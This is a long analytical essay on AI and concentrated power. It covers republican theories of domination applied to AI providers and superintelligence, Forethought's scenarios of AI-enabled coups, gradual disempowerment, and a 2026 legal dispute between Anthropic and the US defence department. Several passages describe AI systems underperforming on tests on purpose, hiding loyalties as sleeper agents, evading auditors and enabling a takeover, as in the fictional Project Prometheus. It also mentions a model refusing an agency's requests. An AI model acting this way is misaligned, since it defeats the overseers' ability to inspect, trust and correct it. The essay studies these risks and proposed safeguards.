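"Epistemic domination" is a name for one version of this threat. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an argument about it, which the political scientist Yascha Mounk published in 2026 in Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. Mounk was testing whether AI could produce a publishable political theory paper. He chose one of Claude's five ideas, gave brief comments on each section and had a draft in under two hours. He checked only a few of the draft's references and expected some mistakes in the rest. The argument deserves to be judged on its merits, but its historical quotations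 need checking.

The paper defines epistemic domination as the capacity to arbitrarily shape the conditions under which a political community forms its beliefs. These conditions include the information people can find, the interpretations that seem plausible to them and the questions they think worth asking. An actor with this capacity dominates the community even without using it, because the community's access to good information depends on that actor's will. Shaping opinion is not arbitrary if professional norms, democratic control or competition adequately constrain it, so an ordinary newspaper editor or teacher does not have this capacity.

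An obvious objection is that older media were concentrated too. The paper agrees, and describes how a few mass-circulation newspapers came to dominate in Victorian Britain even as printing became cheaper. It argues that AI companies differ in three respects:

- **Opacity.** Newspaper readers could compare one paper with another and see what its owner favoured, but users cannot see how an AI system chose its answer.
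- **Personalisation.** Each user may receive something different, so people cannot easily detect a distortion by comparing notes.
- **Generativity.** AI produces new arguments and text, while newspapers and social media mostly selected what people had written.

The experiments support some of these claims better than others. The writing-assistant studies are good evidence for opacity, since most users did not notice the bias. The speed at which AI outargued champion debaters supports the claim about generativity. Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the British experiments. It could still hide a distortion from public view, but those experiments did not test this.

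The paper's summary names Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies that hold this power, but not Anthropic, which makes Claude. The reason may be that the other three are better known, but a reader can't tell from the text whether Claude's training contributed to the omission.

The paper is least convincing when it argues that breaking up a dominant company would not help, because the smaller companies could collectively exercise the same power. For deliberate persuasion, this is true only if the companies push in the same direction, since opposing campaigns largely cancel out. But a break-up would do little about a slant that every company's model shares, like the one Lin and colleagues found in models from several competing companies.

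## What is wrong with depending on a benevolent provider?

The idea of epistemic domination draws on an older theory about what makes people unfree. Suppose the clinic's provider is honest, charges a fair price and has never made a change that hurt a patient. The clinic might still object to depending on it for two reasons. The clinic may be less free simply because the provider could harm it at will, and the provider's good behaviour may not last. A guarantee of good behaviour would answer the second objection but not necessarily the first, so each needs its own argument.

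### The kind master

The republican theory of freedom takes its name from the Roman republic, and its best-known living defender is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit. As Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains, the Romans regarded slaves as unfree however much latitude their masters gave them, because a slave could act only with the master's permission. On his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that

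- it has the capacity to interfere,
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
- the interference affects certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

"Arbitrary" here means unchecked. A provider may have good reasons for every change it makes to the triage model, but its power is still arbitrary if nobody could stop it from making a bad one.

Interference can mean removing an option, replacing it with a costlier one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The clinic's provider can do all of them. It can withdraw the model, charge a new fee for it, or weaken it without saying so, as Anthropic's original policy for Claude Fable 5 allowed for some requests.

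The main rival theory comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. He compared a free choice to a row of open doors. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) replies that there may also be a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. People who walk through then rely on the doorkeeper's permission, even if they never have to ask for it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), which applies the republican theory to technology companies, repeats another of Pettit's examples, a person who heaps praise on a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst. The spouse doesn't interfere, but only because the other person has already given way. A clinic that keeps quiet about a provider's mistakes for fear of losing its discount is in a similar position.

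Some of these examples support the theory better than others. Flattery and silence are real harms that Berlin's theory leaves out. But someone who was certain that a master would never interfere would have no reason to flatter. Republicans hold that this person is also unfree, and their only evidence is the intuition that a contented slave is still a slave. A reader who doesn't share that intuition may find only the argument about reliability convincing.

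### Sparrow's friendly superintelligence

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the theory to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every area. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow thinks that success would not be enough, because we would still be in the position of pets, even if our owner were kind.

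Morgan Luck replied in the same journal, AI & Society. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

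Sparrow spends most of his paper defending the third step. He considers an AI that would interfere only for our own good, and answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He then considers one that would ask what we wanted and carry it out, like a civil service. He argues that this would not be enough either, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must listen to people's reasons and lose their power if they fail to persuade. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but most writers on superintelligence assume that a superintelligent AI could outwit any attempt to overthrow it.

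Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, it would still be able to if it wanted to. To keep our freedom, we would need an AI that could not act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that it would count as an agent. It might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of what our interests were.

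This is the weakest part of the argument, and Sparrow admits that it stretches republican intuitions to their limits. An AI that is certain never to want something is hard to tell apart from one that cannot want it. But nobody knows how to guarantee either, so this difficulty does little to defend any AI that people might actually build.

Luck's reply starts with God. If God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, every one of Sparrow's defences applies to God as well. We could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, and people who would welcome God's existence must reject one of the steps. (An atheist who is glad to be right can accept the conclusion.)

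Luck would change the first step. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against our interests would have to let this happen, while one that dominated us could prevent it. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that raising children without any domination would deprive them of more important things, such as good care and intimacy with their parents. Luck thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have while something is still able to stop us for the right reasons.

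Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would reduce our freedom, and argues only that the loss might be worth it. He is not confident that a real AI would be the right kind of master. His alien example works because he stipulates that the AI judges correctly, but people would need to know that before giving it power. The comparison with parents is also limited, since children grow up and a court can remove them from abusive parents. His case for a benevolent master therefore depends heavily on how reliable the master is.

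### When the master is a company

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that nobody could restrain a superintelligence. But courts can fine a company, customers can leave it and governments can halt its products, as the US government did with Fable in June 2026. A company's domination is therefore a matter of degree, and people can reduce it without giving up the technology. Stopping the research, as Sparrow proposes, would be excessive for a triage service.

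In another respect the case against a company is stronger, because a company can make plans and pursue goals, and Pettit counts any group that can do this as an agent capable of domination. The clinic could therefore complain even if all the company's staff were kind, though Pettit would direct much of the complaint to the state, for passing inadequate laws. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, but this would not rule out domination by the company. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that a bank's lending algorithm could transmit the will of its creators unless citizens can hold the bank's officials to account.

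But it is difficult to hold a provider to account. Hamilton argues that technology companies operate in too many countries for any one state to control them, and change their products faster than regulators can respond. The Fable suspension shows that a government can act quickly when it has legal power over the developer. Other governments could block the service within their borders but could not order the developer to change it.

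### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, shares much of the republicans' unease but thinks they misdescribe its source. In a 2023 book he argues that the wrong in slavery and despotism is subordination, or standing as another person's inferior. Someone can be an inferior by having less status or influence, not only by being in another's power. Subordination requires attitudes as well as power. The stronger party must use or welcome the advantage, or the weaker one must submit to it.

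Kolodny thinks it is a "category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body, so on his view a company cannot be the clinic's superior, although the doctors could be subordinate to the executives who run the company. He also thinks that inequalities of power matter less, or not at all, when something tempers them, such as being brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A clinic that could change providers in an afternoon would therefore have little to complain about.

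Pettit replied in 2026 that Kolodny's account makes goodwill too powerful a remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora lives under her husband Torvald's authority. Pettit argues that if her problem were only subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning, and perhaps regretting his power, even while the law continued to give him that power. On Kolodny's account, an AI executive who sincerely disliked being able to ruin the clinic could likewise solve the clinic's problem without giving up that ability. The weaker party could also end its subordination by refusing to be submissive, which Pettit finds an odd thing to demand of the victim.

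This is a good objection to relying on attitudes alone, but Kolodny asks more of the state. He says officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, answer to citizens for how they use it and live under their own rules. Pettit admits it is not entirely clear whether Kolodny wants a constitution to enforce these conditions or only wants officials to respect them. If a constitution enforced them, the two philosophers would recommend many of the same institutions. They would still disagree about a provider that nobody experiences as a superior, such as a company whose software works unnoticed inside the clinic's records. Pettit's theory better explains what could be wrong with such a provider, because people can be in someone's power without knowing it.

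### Is domination everywhere?

Kolodny also objects that any group of people could gang up on any individual, so if the mere ability to interfere is domination, everyone dominates everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination", since a complaint that applies to all social life isn't worth making. Its example is a class of students who could chase their professor out of the room if they all decided to.

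Pettit distinguishes between an agent that can interfere and the possibility that such an agent might one day exist. The students have no plan, and none of them can expect the others to join in, so no group yet exists with the power to expel the professor. But if the customers of a café are hostile racists, and each knows that the others would back an attack on a newcomer, they are already a group with the power to interfere. By the same reasoning, the clinic is dominated by a provider that knows it can replace the clinic's model tonight, but not by the possibility that all the big providers might one day conspire to cut the clinic off.

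That answer deals with imaginary groups, but real people can also interfere with one another. A strong neighbour could knock you down, and a café owner could refuse to serve you. Pettit narrows the complaint to basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others and getting material resources. He thinks people need only enough security to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. The encyclopedia adds a condition from Frank Lovett's earlier work, that a relationship counts as domination only if leaving it is costly.

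These limits exclude most trivial cases. A provider whose model writes wedding speeches does not dominate its customers in any serious sense. If a clinic uses the model to decide which patients see a doctor, and cannot move its records elsewhere, the complaint of domination is much stronger. The limits also make the theory vaguer, because people will disagree about which liberties are basic and how much security is enough. This vagueness seems acceptable, since dependence on a provider comes in degrees.

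### What would count as adequate control?

A published promise of good behaviour is not enough for republicans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all, and Pettit asks for external checks that remove the option of interfering or make it less attractive. Lovett is less demanding in his later work, where he argues that any public and reliable constraint helps, even one that the weaker party did not choose. By his standard, a rule would count if the clinic could enforce it in court, but not if it appeared only in a company blog post.

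Pettit says that a state dominates its citizens if it can stop them from leaving, single them out, or choose laws without regard to their views. His analysis adapts well to providers.

| Power | What it would mean for the clinic | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in | Leaving would be ruinous | A right to export records and settings in a form that rivals can read |
| Singling people out | The provider could worsen the service for this clinic alone | Published rules, notice of changes, and appeal to someone the provider does not employ |
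| Choosing the rules for everyone | The provider could set any policy that applied to all customers | A say for users or their elected representatives, and a right to challenge the policy in court |

Even with these checks, the clinic would sometimes lose. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", a defeat is fair if people who dislike the decision have good reason to think that the proper procedure would have produced it even without hostility or indifference towards them. Suppose an elected health authority hears from clinics and patients, then decides that no model may tell people with chest pain to stay at home. A doctor who disagrees could reasonably call that tough luck, but not if a provider had quietly made the same change to please its largest hospital customer.

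Pettit allows that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law, as it did in the reversal of Fable's hidden limits. But the critics in that case were numerous and well known, and a clinic complaining about triage thresholds could not count on the same attention. The later suspension of Fable had the opposite weakness, since a government did control the provider but customers had little say. For that reason, a body that checks providers also needs to be checked.

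Money matters to this kind of freedom as well. Pettit notes that when a new technology makes people's hard-won skills worthless, others can exploit their need and get them to accept contracts that are likely to leave them dominated. An income would help people refuse such terms.

### Does secure power make rulers better?

Even if Pettit were wrong about freedom, a benevolent provider might still be unreliable. Its motives can change, its leaders can retire, rivals can push it into decisions it would rather avoid, and flatterers can keep bad news from the people in charge. In 2026, two writers on the online forum LessWrong debated an extreme version of the problem: what would happen if a superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a few. Both would rather avoid that situation, but they disagree about how bad it would be.

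The pessimist, who writes as cousin_it, argues from history that rulers usually treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to Belgians but horrible to the Congolese, whose labour he wanted. The early United States mistreated Native Americans even though it did not need their labour, so a ruler who needed nobody's labour because of superintelligent AI might mistreat people too. Even a well-meaning ruler might force a religion or an ideology on everyone. Rulers also prefer advisers who agree with them, so this one would probably choose an AI that agreed too, and slowly lose touch with reality. If several rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people would tend to win.

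Seth Herd makes the optimistic case, most fully in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that fear, greed and ignorance explain most of the cruelty of past rulers. A monarch who lost power risked torture and death, often along with his family. A ruler whose AI had no rivals would be the first in history to be safe, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd expects such a ruler to improve over decades or centuries of safety, honest advice and criticism, a view he sums up as "secure power probably purifies".

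Flattery is important to Herd's argument. He recalls a Soviet regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled output in later years. Herd believes that this kind of incompetence killed far more people under dictatorships than malice did. He expects a superintelligence to distinguish truth from flattery, and to flatter a ruler only on request. But he acknowledges that leaders tend to collect sycophants and avoid people who raise painful questions, so they might well ask for flattery.

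Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that a truly horrible person would be in charge at 1–10%. He stresses repeatedly that these are guesses. The psychological evidence is indirect because nobody has ever held such power, and his main historical example, Russian serfdom, rests entirely on answers he got from two AI models.

One commenter objects that Herd excuses the powerful by showing that they hurt people for profit or pleasure rather than out of sadism. The commenter points out that most people face such temptations and decent people resist them. Herd answers that profit would no longer be a motive. That would rule out greed for material things, but not the desire for admiration or the conviction that everyone should live as the ruler thinks best. Herd's own list of risks includes a ruler who demands adulation.

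The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws a gloomier conclusion from the same premise. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that elites who no longer need workers lose their incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. He and Herd could both be right, because generosity might become very cheap just as the practical reasons for it disappeared. Whether people were provided for would then depend on what the ruler happened to want.

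Herd's argument is also about a ruler without rivals, but every AI provider has rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investment, and Herd thinks that competing for power makes people worse. If he is right, we have reason to be more suspicious of today's providers, and of anyone trying to become the secure ruler he describes. Pettit's complaint would also still apply, because people would still have a master, even if he had become a better person.

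The clinic may trust a provider's current chief executive, but somebody else will eventually have the job. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading AI companies. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident". If he is right, the next leaders may also be chosen partly by chance.

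### How small risks add up

Suppose that a steward, someone who holds power on others' behalf, has a 2% chance each year of turning bad, whether through a change of heart, a poor successor or pressure from rivals. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad turn in 50 years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A steward with a 2% chance of failing in any given year will therefore probably fail within a working lifetime. To keep the total risk over 50 years below 10%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.2%.

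Herd would reject the assumption of a constant risk, because he expects secure rulers to improve. In the second row of the table, the risk starts at 2% and falls by a tenth every year. In the third row, the risk stays at 2%, but people can replace a bad steward with a good one after two years.

| Assumption | Chance of a bad turn in 50 years | Average years under a bad steward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, no replacement | 64% | 19 |
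| Falling risk, no replacement | 18% | 8 |
| Constant risk, replacement after two years | 64% | 2 |

On these numbers, being able to replace stewards protects people better than having stewards who improve, even though it doesn't prevent the first steward from turning bad. But if the risk fell by half each year, an improving steward would do about as well as a replaceable one. The third row also depends on the assumption that two years is too short to do permanent damage or make replacement impossible, which may be too optimistic for a very powerful AI.

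### What binds today's providers?

Some AI companies have tried to make their goodwill more reliable. According to Angelo, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that he and his six co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what the founders gain when the company puts profit first, though someone with $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. It does not make any of the company's decisions answerable to anyone else. Donors can usually choose which causes to support, so the founders would also decide where the money goes.

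Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does affect who makes decisions. As the company described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. This offers some protection against a bad successor or impatient investors, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. However, the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Customers and the public have no vote. The trust therefore does more to make the provider reliable than to make the clinic free, because the clinic would depend on the trustees' goodwill as well as the managers'.

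One such board, OpenAI's, has already tried to use its powers. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, its legal authority was not enough to make the decision hold without the support of staff and investors, who could leave. Most of them had money at stake in the company, and none of them represented its users.

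Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. It also received about a quarter of the shares. At first, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Before allowing the restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained further commitments, including that a safety committee of the foundation could halt the release of a model. This arrangement comes closer to what Pettit asks for, because both attorneys general are outside the company and voters can remove them, though a clinic in Lisbon has no vote in either state.

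## How could control by a few become permanent?

The ability to replace a bad steward protects people only while they keep it. Past rulers found it hard to entrench themselves because they needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers also need officials to carry out their decisions and workers to produce the wealth they tax, and any of them can stall, strike or talk to a journalist.

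*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. Robots that replaced those soldiers might not have this loyalty. The argument concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control machines that replace soldiers. By late 2026 AI had come much closer to this standard in hacking than in robotics.

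### Three ways to do without people

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one of Forethought's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. If the managers later wanted something harmful but legal, no engineer would be left to object. In another example, an army under pressure from a rival deploys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

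Telling robot soldiers to refuse bad orders would not be enough. Leaders have legitimate authority, and few people would want an army that decided for itself which orders to follow. In a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires, the robots would have to take a side.

AI could also appear to serve one institution while secretly working for someone else. Researchers have built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception easy to detect, and thought it would be very hard to build into a major model without colleagues noticing. That could change once AI does the developers' work. A chief executive could order AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal, that model could help build the one after it, and no other human would have to know. Detection methods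 should improve too, but auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or no access to its training data.

Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Companies already keep some of their best models to themselves, and Forethought expects access to narrow within companies too. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use of a model while employees got a limited version, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access for their work. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Someone with sole use of these copies could design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign with far more expert labour than any opponent. They could also hide the models' capabilities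 from outsiders by telling the models to underperform on tests.

### Project Prometheus

Forethought combines all three dangers in a fictional scenario set in 2030:

1. The US government merges frontier AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority.
2. The project builds AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
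3. Reeves begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce does it.
4. The armed forces test the new systems but find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone who could check its work. They deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves.
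5. The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves does not start out planning a coup, and many AI researchers share his fear of the Pentagon. This makes the story more useful than one about a villain, because screening out obviously power-hungry candidates would not have stopped him. A team of 50 human researchers might have, because they would all have had to keep the secret through several generations of models, while Reeves only had to keep it himself.

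The safeguards that Forethought proposes would intervene at different points in such a plot.

| Danger | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| One project gets far ahead | Share capabilities with outside auditors and several public bodies | Avoid merging the projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and give legislators and courts oversight of any merged project |
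| AI staff obey one person | Train models to follow the law, log how staff use them, and keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development | Require these measures through contracts and laws |
| Someone inserts a hidden loyalty | Have several people review all code, and let auditors examine the model's internals and training data | Build up enough technical expertise to oversee the developers |
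| The armed forces deploy disloyal machines | Write limits on use into government contracts | Buy from several independent developers, and let nobody command enough machines for a coup |
| The machines start to obey a usurper | Train them to refuse illegal orders | Install remote off-switches that people control |

Some of these safeguards work only in combination. For example, developers could record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and later check the weights against it for tampering. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that Reeves had inserted during training, so auditors would also have to examine the training itself.

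Powerful leaders could also remove many of the safeguards. Forethought answers that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who might never try without an easy chance. It adds that government leaders could not remove some safeguards alone, such as a supplier's terms of service. A dispute in 2026 tested how much protection such terms give.

### When nobody needs to stage a coup

People could also lose power slowly and legally. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe one way in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on both states and companies. Firms would stop hiring junior staff, then automate the jobs above them. As wages shrank, governments would get more of their revenue from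 AI companies and less from workers, and governments and companies would both have less reason to invest in people.

Suppose a state spends $100,000 educating a nurse and gets back $150,000 in tax over her career. The spending pays for itself even if the government doesn't care about nurses or patients. If AI takes over nursing and no other job replaces it, the state gets nothing back, and the nurse can no longer pressure it by striking. She still has a vote, but the government has one less reason to protect it.

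The resource curse is not inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before the new revenue arrives. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. A state that could do without nearly everyone's labour would be a more extreme case than any oil state.

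Forethought makes a similar comparison with oil states, and argues that if leaders no longer depend on citizens' prosperity, citizens are less able to resist a coup. A gradual concentration of power could therefore make a sudden seizure easier.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without human participation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues describe the implicit checks this creates, such as withdrawing labour, choosing what to buy and voting. AI could weaken all of these checks at once, and each loss could speed up the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws, while AI-written media persuaded people to accept the change.

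In this account, even the people at the top may lose control. A hospital group, its insurer and its regulator might all let AI make their decisions because it is faster and cheaper. A chief executive who overruled the AI to protect patients would raise costs and lose business to a less scrupulous group. The health service could then drift away from what any of the owners wanted, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Owners with obedient AI could in principle agree to stop, but companies and countries often fail to make such agreements even when all of them would benefit.

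The three accounts therefore disagree about who ends up in control. After an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group is in control. Under the intelligence curse, control belongs to the states and companies that own the AI, which may still compete with one another but no longer need anyone else. Under gradual disempowerment, there may be no human in control. That outcome would not count as extreme power concentration under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires someone to exercise the power.

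The accounts also imply different remedies. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would find none in either of the slower scenarios. Dividing control among 20 AI companies would make a coup much harder, but it would not help a nurse if none of them needed her.

### How experts rank the risk

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity over the next five years, scoring 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, so the order among the top four means little.

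The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% named power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% covers more than coups and permanent rule. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The study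 is therefore weak evidence of how likely this risk is, though it gives good reason to think that specialists regard it as one of the most serious.

For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. For power centralisation, these are also the parties most likely to gain that power. One participant said that AI developers are often the best placed to capture the technology's benefits. The hope is that governments and developers will restrain each other.

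### Can a provider and a state check each other?

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, tested that hope in 2026. It had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both capabilities that a usurper would want. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

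The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

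On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during a six-month transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Hegseth objected to letting "unelected tech executives" decide what the armed forces may do. This is a serious argument, close to the republican objection to unchecked power, since Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. It supports the department taking its business elsewhere, which nobody disputed its right to do, but not forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic.

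The court papers also show how little control the provider had. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, or read what users type into it. Its two restrictions were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce. It could refuse to sign a new contract, or it could train a model to decline certain tasks before the department received it. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time the talks collapsed.

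### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about a contract and told him they were "very close".

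The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. It was applying a law that covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, whereas the law in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

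Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The evidence included a case in which Claude had refused a government agency's requests. Judge Lin had given a milder account of what appears to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The worry has some basis, because unexpected refusals could cost lives in combat, but the department could have addressed it by testing the model.

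Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

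The outcome matters for safeguards against coups. Forethought wants developers to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but the majority's reasoning would let a government exclude a developer for building such refusals into its models. A government could still ask for these refusals in its own contracts, though a leader who intended to misuse military AI would be the least likely to do so.

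The state can check a provider by excluding the company, threatening to commandeer its product or halting access to a model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June. The main limit on its power over Anthropic was that it still wanted the company's products. While the lawsuits continued, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

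Competition therefore strengthens the state's check on AI companies but weakens their check on the state. When several suppliers offer similar quality, the state can easily replace one that misbehaves, but it can also replace one that refuses to help it abuse its power. If one provider had a long lead, both its refusals and its threats would carry more weight. A limit that Congress wrote into law, or that every supplier insisted on, would hold better than a limit in one company's contract.

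Courts checked the state slowly and only in part. The California court provisionally blocked one of the two designations on 26 March, about a month after the announcement, but its full ruling took six months. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to manage military procurement during a war, and described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These delays may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but Reeves would have needed only a few days.

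### Rivals, factories and slow adoption

One objection is that no company or state is far enough ahead to dominate the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Forethought agrees that this lowers the risk of a coup, partly because rival developers' AI systems could monitor one another. The protection would weaken if a government merged the companies or one of them pulled ahead by automating its own research. Rivalry also pushes armies to deploy machines quickly and companies to replace workers, so it does little to prevent the slower routes to permanent control and may speed them up.

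Another objection is that AI depends on people to mine copper, maintain power stations and make chips, nearly all of which come from one company in Taiwan. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

A usurper's dependence on other people is a better argument against permanent rule than against a coup. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene, so a usurper would not need to automate the economy before seizing power. But until machines could run the economy, workers could strike and foreign suppliers could cut off the supply of chips. A usurper would have to survive that period to become entrenched.

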